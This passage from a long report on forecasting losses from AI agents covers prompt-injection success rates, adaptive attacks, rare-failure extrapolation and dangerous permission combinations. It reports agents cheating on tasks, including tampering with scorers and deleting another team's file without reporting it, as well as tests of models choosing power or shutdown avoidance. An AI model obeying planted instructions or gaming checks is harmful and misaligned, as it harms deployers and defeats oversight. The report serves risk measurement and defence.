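| Latest Claude models, no added safeguards (average) | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

OpenAI's automatic review removed about two thirds of the successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's check had almost none to remove, because the Claude models rarely followed the planted instructions. So p depends on the mode a model runs in as well as the model itself, and a deployer who turns off the review to save time may be changing p as well as the agent's permissions.

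Anthropic paid for the test and used it to promote a product, so it deserves more suspicion than a test by someone with no commercial interest in the result. The design is respectable, but several details complicate the comparison. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they might carry over especially well to other Claude models, which would make the zero more impressive. But Anthropic may have already fixed the weaknesses they exploited in Opus 4.7. The test also left out the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic build into their own browser extensions, and OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

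An attack that never succeeds in testing may still have a success rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3/n. With 720 independent attempts, the bound is about 0.4%. But if those attempts are ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, runs of the same scenario may largely repeat one another. If they repeat one another completely, there are only 72 independent attempts, and the bound is about 4%.

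The true rate probably lies between these bounds, since the same attack on the same model often works one time and fails the next. Survey statisticians correct for correlated repeats by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of repeats and r is how strongly they correlate. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 720 attempts count as about 131 independent ones, and the bound is 2.3%. Nobody outside the test can calculate r when every attempt failed, so a cautious forecaster should use the higher bound. Running 720 different scenarios once each would have been more informative than running 72 scenarios ten times.

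A campaign of 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about a third of the time at the 0.4% bound, and about 98% of the time at 4%. The test results are consistent with both rates. Estimating failure rates below these bounds takes additional assumptions about how failures are distributed.

### Attacks designed for the defence

The bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that less than a month after Anthropic published the result, Johann Rehberger tried an attack he had designed for Claude Code's auto mode and succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. Heaton, a technology consultant, argues that a score of this kind supports a much narrower claim than buyers assume, though he doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty. Both results can be correct, because a system may resist every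 attack in a test and still fail against one designed for it.

A fixed set of attacks understates this danger partly because its score is an average over many attacks, whereas an attacker needs only the best one. The set also isn't adapted to defences its designers had never seen, and it becomes outdated as developers train new models against known attacks. Dziemian and colleagues make this complaint about existing benchmarks, noting that recent adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, have easily beaten defences with reported attack success rates of 0%. Their remedy is to repeat the contest with new scenarios and new models.

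Whether a model shows zero successful attacks can depend on the test. PromptArmor, a security company, reports that attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark built around long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. It says it knows of no other benchmark in which any attack on the model has succeeded. PromptArmor has an interest in making its test look hard, but if the claim is true, anyone who consulted a different benchmark would have seen no successful attacks on a model that attackers can fool.

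Replacing a measured 0% with 60% to 80% in every forecast would be a mistake, because Rehberger is an expert who chose the target and kept working until something succeeded, and most planted instructions that an agent encounters will be far cruder. A sensible compromise is to estimate p separately for mass-produced attacks and for attacks designed for the product. The forecaster can take the first rate from a benchmark and the second from a few days of work by a hired expert, and then has to judge how many of each kind will arrive. In a thousand planted instructions, ten good ones that work 60% of the time would do more damage than 990 poor ones that work 0.4% of the time.

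### Whether the rate is falling

Across the whole market, p has barely changed. In an earlier contest, run by UK AISI and Gray Swan in spring 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get agents to misbehave and succeeded about 62,000 times (Gray Swan, 2025). That is 3.4%, against 3.2% in the later contest. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes a November 2026 challenge in which success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The spread between the best and worst models was, if anything, wider than before. These comparisons are rough because the contests used different scenarios and models, Gray Swan's challenges include users' attempts to make a model break its own rules as well as prompt injections, and participants have had time to improve. Still, the comparisons give deployers little support for assuming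 that all models are becoming safer.

Comparisons between models on the same test look more encouraging. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that drop comes from the collection itself, which includes attacks chosen because they had worked on the older model but none chosen because they had worked on the newer one. Digital Applied (2026) gives figures from the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. Adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8.

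Even this may not be a trend, because the newer model was not safer on every test. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark, but places it between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on tests of coding and computer-use safety.

Results from different tests are even harder to compare. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. The attack success rates for coding are therefore 0% for Opus 4.6, 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Fable 5, but the differences could come from the models or from the attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says OpenAI reported in October 2026 that the model withstood 97.13% of indirect injections. The remaining 2.87% is far below the 19.03% that Trajectory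 Labs found for GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, but OpenAI and Trajectory Labs used different attacks. GPT-6 Sol also scored 99.99% against direct injections, but that score doesn't measure the risk from indirect injections, such as those in emails an agent reads.

The evidence for Google's Gemini 4 models is comparative. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on the prompt-injection part of Gray Swan's tracker, while attackers broke Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the campaign formula implies a success rate of about 17% per attempt. Gray Swan's November challenge gave 11.4% for the same model. The difference between the two tests gives a rough sense of how much error to allow for.

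For the leading developers' models, p is probably falling, perhaps three- to fivefold from one model to a later one on the same test, but no published series is long or consistent enough to support a yearly rate. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since succeeded the Claude and GPT models in these comparisons, so a forecaster should check whether the same test has been repeated on the current model before using any of these figures. For a deployer who stays with one of these developers, a reasonable range for the next year is from no change in p to a fivefold fall, though this is a judgement based on a handful of comparisons.

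A fall of that size would keep the invented firm within its risk tolerance for only one more year. Suppose better models cut p from one in ten to one in 50 by 2028, and it stayed there. The yearly chance of a $5 million loss would be 0.2% in 2028, within the firm's tolerance of 0.5%, but would rise to 1% in 2029. The fall would make more difference on the test that compares expected loss with the cost of human approval. From 2029 the expected loss would be $70,000 a year, well under the $200,000 that approval costs.

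### Failures without an attacker

For a failure with no adversary, p is the chance that an agent does something harmful when an ordinary task gives it the opportunity. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, offers one measure. It recorded how often agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work or crossing a boundary they should have respected. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

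| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The ranking differs from the one for prompt injection, where Google's newest models did well, so a low p for one flaw doesn't imply a low p for another. The newer models generally cheated less than the older ones from the same developer, and Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5. But Gray Swan repeated each scenario variant only five times, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of models with similar scores therefore means little, though the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

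A forecaster can't use these rates directly in the risk formula, because the scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat and nobody has published how often ordinary work does. If a firm's agent met 50 comparable situations a year, it would cheat about twice at Opus 5.5's rate and about 31 times at Gemini 3.8 Flash's. In many of those cases, the only harm to the firm would be a badly done job. To estimate losses, the forecaster would need to know how many involved something like the deleted file.

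Instructions also make a large difference. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, once with ordinary instructions and twice with progressively stricter warnings against cheating, and audited all 1,518 records. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest warning, but four models cheated more when warned. One earlier audit of similar tests found cheating in 0.3% of records, and another found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The rates differ partly because of what the auditors counted, and presumably also because of how hard they looked. A deployer should therefore measure cheating with the instructions its own agents receive, and have someone read a sample of the records.

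Automated monitors also miss cases. UK AISI used a language model to search its test records for cheating, which it defines as going outside the scope of a task or doing something the rules forbid, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. According to The Decoder, it also warned that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stayed constant, because more capable models may find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect. More harmful methods would increase the average loss in the formula. Harder detection is a worse problem for a forecaster, because the measured p could fall from one year to the next just because the monitor missed more cases.

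## Predicting rare failures from small tests

A failure that occurs once in a million runs has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a thousand-run test. The invented firm's assistant handles a million runs a year, so it would have about one such failure a year, with no warning from the test. Running a million tests would help, but the firm would have to pay for them again with every new model. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, proposed a cheaper method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They measure how close each test query comes to causing the failure, then extrapolate from the queries that come closest.

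### Elicitation probability

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth. The chance that a particular query produces a particular behaviour is called the elicitation probability. A pass-or-fail test doesn't measure this probability, so two planted emails that both fail to fool an assistant get the same result, even if one would work once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion.

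Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

**score = −log(−log p)**

A probability of 0.01% becomes −2.22, 1% becomes −1.53 and 50% becomes 0.37. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so a line drawn on it can continue as far as the forecaster likes without predicting a probability above 100%. The next step is to take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line that relates each score to the share of queries above it:

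**log(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b**

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Under this theory, the highest values in large samples from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, whose upper tail is a straight line on this plot. They argue for it by loose analogy with the way models improve as training continues. Their measurements support it better, because the scores often did fall roughly on a line.

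### A worked example

Suppose a tester writes 1,000 emails with planted instructions and measures how often each one fools an assistant. This assistant is also invented, and is much harder to fool than the firm's. The results for the ten most effective emails are below. The share for the email ranked i is i/1,001, a common convention.

| Rank | Elicitation probability | Score | Log of share |
|---|---|---|---|
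| 1 | 1.0% | −1.53 | −6.91 |
| 2 | 0.36% | −1.73 | −6.22 |
| 3 | 0.18% | −1.84 | −5.81 |
| 4 | 0.10% | −1.93 | −5.52 |
| 5 | 0.065% | −1.99 | −5.30 |
| 6 | 0.043% | −2.05 | −5.12 |
| 7 | 0.030% | −2.09 | −4.96 |
| 8 | 0.022% | −2.13 | −4.83 |
| 9 | 0.017% | −2.16 | −4.71 |
| 10 | 0.013% | −2.19 | −4.61 |

If the other 990 probabilities are negligible, sending each email once would have had about a 2% chance of producing any failures. An ordinary least-squares fit gives a = −3.45 and b = −12.19. In a deployment with 100,000 such emails, the most effective one should have a share of about 1/100,000, whose log is −11.51. Solving −11.51 = −3.45 × score − 12.19 gives a score of about −0.2, which converts back to a predicted probability of about 30%, compared with one success in 100 tries for the most effective email in the test.

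That 30% is the **worst-query risk**, the highest elicitation probability among all the queries in deployment. The same line gives two other measures.

**Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the line predicts that one email in 11,000 will exceed it, or about nine of the 100,000. No email in the test came near 10%.

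**Aggregate risk** is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the campaign formula with a separate probability for each query. In the example, aggregate risk is over 99%. The assistant is expected to obey about five of the 100,000 emails, and about four of those five would be more effective than any email in the test. Scaling up the test's average would have predicted fewer than two obeyed emails.

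To estimate expected yearly loss, the forecaster needs the average elicitation probability across all triggers, which is p in the risk formula. Worst-query risk is more useful when forecasting attacks by someone who can search for an effective email and then send it repeatedly.

The forecast depends heavily on a few observations. If the top email had worked 3% of the time instead of 1%, with the other nine unchanged, the forecast of worst-query risk would have been 53%.

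### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests concerned misuse. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries designed to extract an answer. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They compared their method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a log-normal baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

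The line's forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they encourage a developer to release something unsafe. But an unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the line tends to overestimate the risk.

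| Quantity forecast | Average error of the line, in powers of ten | Average error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, misuse | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, misuse | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, misuse | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The forecasts were off by 1.7 powers of ten on average, a factor of 50, even though 72% of them were within a factor of ten. The other 28% must therefore have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was under two percentage points. The method supplies no error bars, so a forecaster can't tell from a forecast alone whether it is good or terrible. Averaging the forecasts from many test sets roughly halved the error for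 behaviour frequency.

Most of these results also measure harm indirectly, by the probability that the model produces one particular sentence, which its developer can calculate without sampling any answers. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled real answers and checked them for a key term. In the cases where no test query had more than a 50% chance of producing the term but some deployment query did, the forecast gave warning 75% of the time.

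The experiments on misaligned choices more closely resemble failures that occur without an adversary. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a general model into, say, a sales or medical assistant. They asked the resulting assistants multiple-choice questions in which one option meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model elsewhere. The worst-query forecasts were much more accurate here, partly because the probabilities were larger to begin with. When no system prompt in the test had raised the probability of the misaligned option above 50%, the average error rose to 0.19 powers of ten. But as the researchers caution, a multiple-choice answer is weak evidence of what an agent would do with a real shutdown command.

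The researchers also tested whether the method could help decide how to spend a fixed testing budget. A tester looking for the single most effective attack query can buy many queries from a cheap model or fewer from a model that costs 10 to 100 times as much. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, a modest but useful gain over the 54% expected from always choosing the option that won more often. Where the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

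### Measuring the probabilities themselves

The method needs an elicitation probability for each query, and measuring one directly takes many runs. A tester would have to send the tenth email in the example 10,000 times to see it succeed even once or twice. Doing that for all 1,000 emails would take ten million runs. Testers could avoid many of these runs by stopping early on emails that look unlikely to rank in the top ten, since the others don't affect the line.

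Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, offer a better solution for anyone with access to a model's internals. They first show that testing one answer per question can miss most of the questions a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They put 313 harmful questions, with no jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training), to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when giving only their most likely answer. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, Llama answered 74% of the questions harmfully at least once, and Qwen 64%.

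They use importance sampling, which means sampling from a model that fails more often and then correcting for the difference. To make that model, they copy the original and partly remove the direction in its internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so the copy refuses less. To keep the copy close to the original, they can blend the two models' word choices or let the copy write the opening words and the original finish. They search for the combination of settings that should give the steadiest estimates. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it.

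Suppose the copy gives 500 answers, of which 100 are harmful, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each harmful answer. The original's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 100 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original 500 times would have about a 5% chance of producing any harmful answer. In the experiments, this approach matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It worked for sycophancy and made-up facts as well as for harmful requests, and it reduced the number of samples most where failures were rarest.

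The most troubling result for a forecaster is that rewording a question can greatly change a model's chance of giving a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 questions, without trying to break the target model's defences. One question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated one-in-a-million chance of drawing a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4, while its worst rewording had a 19% chance. The researchers sampled too few answers to confirm the one-in-a-million figure, but direct sampling did confirm the effect of rewording. With 100 answers per question, the share of questions that drew at least one harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from 5% to 31% when the researchers used the worst rewordings. A test set with only one wording of each question can therefore miss most of the danger even when it covers every topic.

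They also report that estimates on 30% of the reworded questions accurately predicted worst-case risk on the other 70%. This is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it sounds because they split the questions at random, so rewordings of the same question could appear in both groups. The second group was also little more than twice the size of the first, whereas Jones and colleagues extrapolated by factors of ten to 900.

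Later methods can estimate the probabilities of rarer events. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains the altered copy by adjusting its weights, and estimates probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, this took on average over 800 times less computing than plain sampling. The method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) found no events rarer than about one in 100,000 when Yang and colleagues tried it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples the original model instead of an altered copy, and shifts effort towards half-finished answers that seem to be heading for the failure.

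Long outputs are a problem for any method that uses an altered copy of the model, because the correction for an answer is the product of the corrections for each word or word fragment. A correction factor of 1.05 at every step multiplies to about 11 after 50 steps and about 10²¹ after 1,000, and a few samples then dominate the estimate. Yang and colleagues tested outputs of at most 50 steps on two small models, and most of their rare events were the appearance of a particular word or fragment. An agent that works for an hour produces far more text. Most deployers rent their models and can't alter them, so they would have to ask the developer for such estimates or use repeated sampling.

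### What breaks when an agent gains a permission

Extrapolating from small tests is reasonable when only the volume of work grows. For example, a firm whose agent will handle 100 times as many emails next year can estimate the failures this will bring if the model, the permissions and the mix of emails stay the same. Extrapolation is less reliable when the agent gains a new permission, because those conditions no longer all hold.

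**Future queries may not resemble the test.** Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source and say they didn't study shifts between the two. Even with a shared source, a test can miss rare queries that appear in deployment. If one email in 20,000 belongs to some especially effective kind, a test of 1,000 has about a 5% chance of including one, while a deployment of 100,000 should contain about five. If the test includes none, the line describes only the ordinary emails.

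Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested this weakness. They took real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a model would open its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true figure was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. They used only 44 test prompts, so a larger test would probably give more accurate forecasts. In another experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. When the test contained only the mildest kind of attack and deployment contained the stronger kinds, the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

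Their remedy is to retrain the model until the line fits, which cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. In some early runs on the toxic prompts, however, the retrained models mostly answered in asterisks. The remedy requires the ability to retrain the model and examples of the kinds of input the agent will encounter.

A new permission creates this problem almost by definition. When the invented firm's assistant gains access to the contracts folder, it starts to read documents that no earlier test included. It can also do new harm, such as sending a contract to a stranger. The chance of that was zero while it couldn't open the folder, and extrapolating from old test scores can't predict the new chance.

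Replaying real traffic is a good way to make a test representative when only the model changes. To study this approach, OpenAI preregistered predictions of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour after release. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), replaying past conversations with the new model predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for behaviours whose rate changed by at least half. A baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts was right 54% of the time. Where rates changed less, assuming that the old rate would continue was more accurate for six of nine behaviours. Agents with tools were the hardest case, because their behaviour depends on files, connected services and other things outside the conversation. A firm adding a permission also has no past traffic that uses it.

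The misuse experiments modelled attackers who write queries without learning from the results. *SCARCE* (2026) models the mix of users more realistically, as mostly ordinary people plus a small, adjustable share of attackers, but the forecaster still has to supply that share. The larger problem is that attackers reuse what works, as participants in Gray Swan's contest apparently did. In the worked example, the average planted email succeeds about 0.005% of the time and the best of 100,000 about 30% of the time, but an attacker who searches may find one that good in far fewer tries. For such attackers, the worst-query forecast is better read as a lower bound on the risk than as an upper bound.

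In the experiments, each query got one answer, which either showed the behaviour or didn't, but an agent takes many actions in response to one request. If each action independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of going badly wrong, this will happen in about one in 2,000 runs of five actions and about one in 50 runs of 200 actions. Some harms also need a combination of steps. For example, opening a contract and sending an email are each harmless, but doing one after the other may not be. A permission that lets an agent work for longer or combine more tools therefore changes the elicitation probability of every request, including those already tested.

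Neither Jones and colleagues nor Schwarzer and Niekum tested a forecast across a change in permissions, so advice on what to measure again has to rest on reasoning. The easiest first step is to rerun the old test's most effective emails with the new permission switched on, because these came closest to causing a failure. If their probabilities of success rise, the old line no longer holds. Even if they don't, the new inputs and the new harms need separate tests. For the contracts folder, that means planting instructions in contracts as well as in emails, wording each attack in several ways, and counting a run as a failure if a contract leaves the firm at any point.

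The tester should repeat whole runs, each as long as the agent's real tasks, and calculate the elicitation probability per run. This requires a safe copy of the tools, because actions such as deleting a database can't be repeated thousands of times on the real system, but such copies have limits. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated tests of customer-service agents in which any tool that could change something returned an invented response. The tests caught failed tool calls quickly but did not cover side effects or anything that persists from one run to the next, which may account for most of the harm when an agent can alter records.

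A small pilot can then supply real inputs. Fifty employees using the new permission for a month would show the firm what its contracts and requests look like, and it could fit a new line to their scores. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing this after release by tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far and updating the forecast as traffic arrives. The firm would have to replay live requests in the safe copy to score them, but it would detect a shift in its inputs from the scores, possibly before the shift caused a loss.

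## Identifying the permissions that turn a flaw into harm

Two terms in the risk formula depend on permissions: h, the chance that an agent can do harm once the flaw is triggered, and s, the average loss when it does. Neither rises smoothly as the agent gains permissions. Access to a mailbox adds little to h if the agent can't send anything out, and permission to send mail adds less if the agent has nothing confidential to send. An agent with one of these permissions may work for years without trouble, then become dangerous once it gets the other. A forecaster therefore has to estimate h and s for combinations of permissions, and know which harmful combinations an agent nearly has.

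### The confused deputy

Computer scientists encountered this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, would write debugging notes to any file the user named. Hardy's team later gave the compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could record statistics about its own use. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to write debugging notes to that file, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

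Hardy insists that the code for debugging notes was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became wrong when the team added the new permission, even though nobody had changed the code. To foresee the problem, the team would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own home directory, and no way to indicate which it was using. An agent is in much the same position when it has its owner's permissions and takes instructions from whatever it reads.

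Patching the rules didn't work well. Each new permission opened holes in programs that had been secure, and each restriction broke programs that had worked. The last version Hardy wrote down of the conditions for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. He preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and authorise its use. Under that design, the compiler would write its statistics with its own capability and the debugging notes with one that the user supplied, so a user with no right to the billing file could not have made the compiler write to it.

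Capabilities help less with agents. A compiler's programmers decide in advance which authority to use for each job, but a language model decides as it works, after reading text that an attacker may have written. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) relates freedom from confused deputy attacks to information-flow integrity, which roughly means that untrusted input can't influence actions that require trust. In an ordinary agent, anything the model has read may influence anything it does next. Giving the model a narrow set of capabilities still limits the damage it can do.

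### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Even the ability to load an image from a web address or show the user a link to click can meet the third condition, because the agent can put stolen information in the address.

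Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of leak, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave. This lowered h in the risk formula but left p, the chance that the model obeys a planted instruction, roughly unchanged, so the harm can return whenever someone opens another channel. Users can do this themselves through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools from different suppliers, and no single vendor can see the whole combination. Even one grant can be enough, as with GitHub's MCP connector, which could read issues that strangers had posted, read private code and publish proposed changes.

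Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

"Change state" covers actions such as deleting a record or making a payment. If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants supervision by a person or some other reliable check. In its example, an email assistant receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's inbox. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, B by giving it no access to real data, or C by having a person approve each message to a new recipient. Willison (2025), in *New prompt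 injection papers*, welcomed the rule because his trifecta had left out attacks that do damage without stealing anything.

Willison, posting as simonw, also objected to Meta's diagram marking the combination of A and C as safe, because an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm without any private data. One of the rule's authors replied that B was meant to include every system that matters, so an agent without B could only change things in a sandbox or somewhere similarly isolated. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". The reply answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply. An agent that can post from a company's public account can badly embarrass the company without any private data, so the account has to count as sensitive. The developer must therefore think about what each permission could do before sorting them into A, B and C.

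Deciding what counts as untrustworthy is no easier. A company's customer database looks like internal data, but if strangers can add text to it through a web form, an attacker can plant an instruction there.

Critics also complain that the most useful agents need all three properties, which leaves them dependent on human approval. Meta concedes that some popular uses won't fit the rule, such as background work where asking a person would be disruptive, and that users may confirm a warning without reading it. These problems weaken the rule as a safeguard but matter less for a forecast. A forecaster can use the rule to identify agents whose safety depends on human approval, then measure how often approvers catch a bad request.

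Willison argues against only making the model harder to fool and leaving its permissions alone. He cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), in which adaptive attacks got past most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time. That is a good reason not to rely on filters alone. But the Rule of Two is better at finding dangerous combinations than at ranking them, because it ignores p and so treats an agent that obeys one planted instruction in 10,000 the same as one that obeys one in ten.

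### Finding the dangerous sets

No published method turns a list of permissions into values for h and s. The procedure below draws on these rules and on reliability engineering, where analysts look for the smallest sets of faults that can make a system fail.

1. **List the permissions.** The list should include what the agent inherits from the account it runs under, and any passwords or keys stored where it can find them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may open a system without settling which actions the agent is authorised to take there. For this step, what the credential allows is what counts.
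2. **List what each flaw could do with them.** For prompt injection, the forecaster asks what a stranger would want from this agent. For failures without an adversary, the question is what the agent might do by mistake while trying to finish its work.
3. **Find the smallest sets that complete a harm.** Twelve permissions can combine in 4,096 ways, so it is quicker to start from a harm and work backwards. If removing any one permission would prevent the harm, the set is as small as it can be.
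4. **Grade each set.** Size is the likely loss, reach is the number of people and systems affected, and reversibility is whether anyone can undo the damage in time.
5. **Mark the sets that are one grant short.** These are the places where the next permission will make h or s jump.

Forecasters need to check for each product whether an agent's actions can be undone. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 reported incidents and concluded that what people can see, stop and undo depends on both the model and how a company deploys the agent. In some cases with more autonomous agents, the harm reached people who had never used the agent.

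The table shows an invented office assistant through six permission grants. The last column leaves out harms that need only one permission, such as deleting a file by mistake, because from the start they are only one grant away.

| Permission granted | Harm it completes | Size and reach | Reversible? | Harm now one grant away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read incoming mail | Misleading summary | Small; one employee | Yes | Fraudulent mail (needs sending); stolen payment (needs paying) |
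| Read old mail | None | None | Not applicable | Leak of old mail (needs sending) |
| Send mail without approval | Fraudulent mail; leak of old mail | Medium; the employee's contacts | No | Leak of contracts (needs the folder) |
| Read the contracts folder | Leak of contracts | Large; all clients | No | None |
| Change and delete contracts | Lost or altered contracts | Large; all clients | Yes, if the assistant can't reach the backups | None |
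| Pay invoices | Stolen or mistaken payment | Up to the payment limit each time; the firm | Sometimes, if the bank acts quickly | None |

A reviewer who asked only what new harm each permission allowed would approve access to old mail. But with that access in place, the next permission exposes years of correspondence. If the firm had granted the two permissions in the opposite order, access to old mail would have been the one that made the leak possible, and the reviewer might have noticed. Each new permission therefore needs to be checked against everything the agent already has.

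### From sets to numbers

Once the forecaster has the sets, h is the share of the flaw's firings that the agent's permissions can turn into harm, multiplied by the share of those that get past the remaining controls. For example, h for the invented firm's mail assistant rose from 0.05 to 0.50 over two years. Suppose half the planted instructions the assistant obeys can be carried out by email and half are requests for contracts.

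| Year | Share its permissions allow | Share that gets past controls | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1/2 | 1/10 (employees miss one bad draft in ten) | 0.05 |
| 2028 | 1/2 | 1/2 (a filter on outgoing mail misses half) | 0.25 |
| 2029 | All | 1/2 | 0.50 |

Permission to send mail raises h by weakening a control. Access to the contracts folder raises it by making it possible to carry out more of the attackers' demands.

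The average loss, s, is the mean of the losses for each set, weighted by how often harm comes through that set. In 2028, harmful events cost the firm $150,000 on average. From 2029, half of harmful events are still of that kind and half are contract leaks. If a contract leak costs $550,000 on average, s is $350,000, the figure in the firm's forecast. Separate estimates for each kind of loss are easier to check than the combined one, because the firm can compare a contract leak with data breaches at similar companies.

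A forecaster can use the same numbers to calculate how much removing a permission would save. The firm's expected loss from 2029 is $350,000 a year. Removing access to the contracts folder would return it to the 2028 figure of $75,000. Keeping that access but having employees approve outgoing mail again would lower the loss to $70,000, if they still missed one bad draft in ten. Together, these savings come to $555,000, which is more than the whole loss, because a contract leak needs both permissions and removing either one prevents most of the loss. Assigning a separate amount of risk to each permission and adding the amounts will therefore give the wrong total.

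Several permissions can each be a cause of the same incident. For a deployer, the most useful one to identify is usually the one the agent could have done its job without.

### EchoLeak and the overlooked way out

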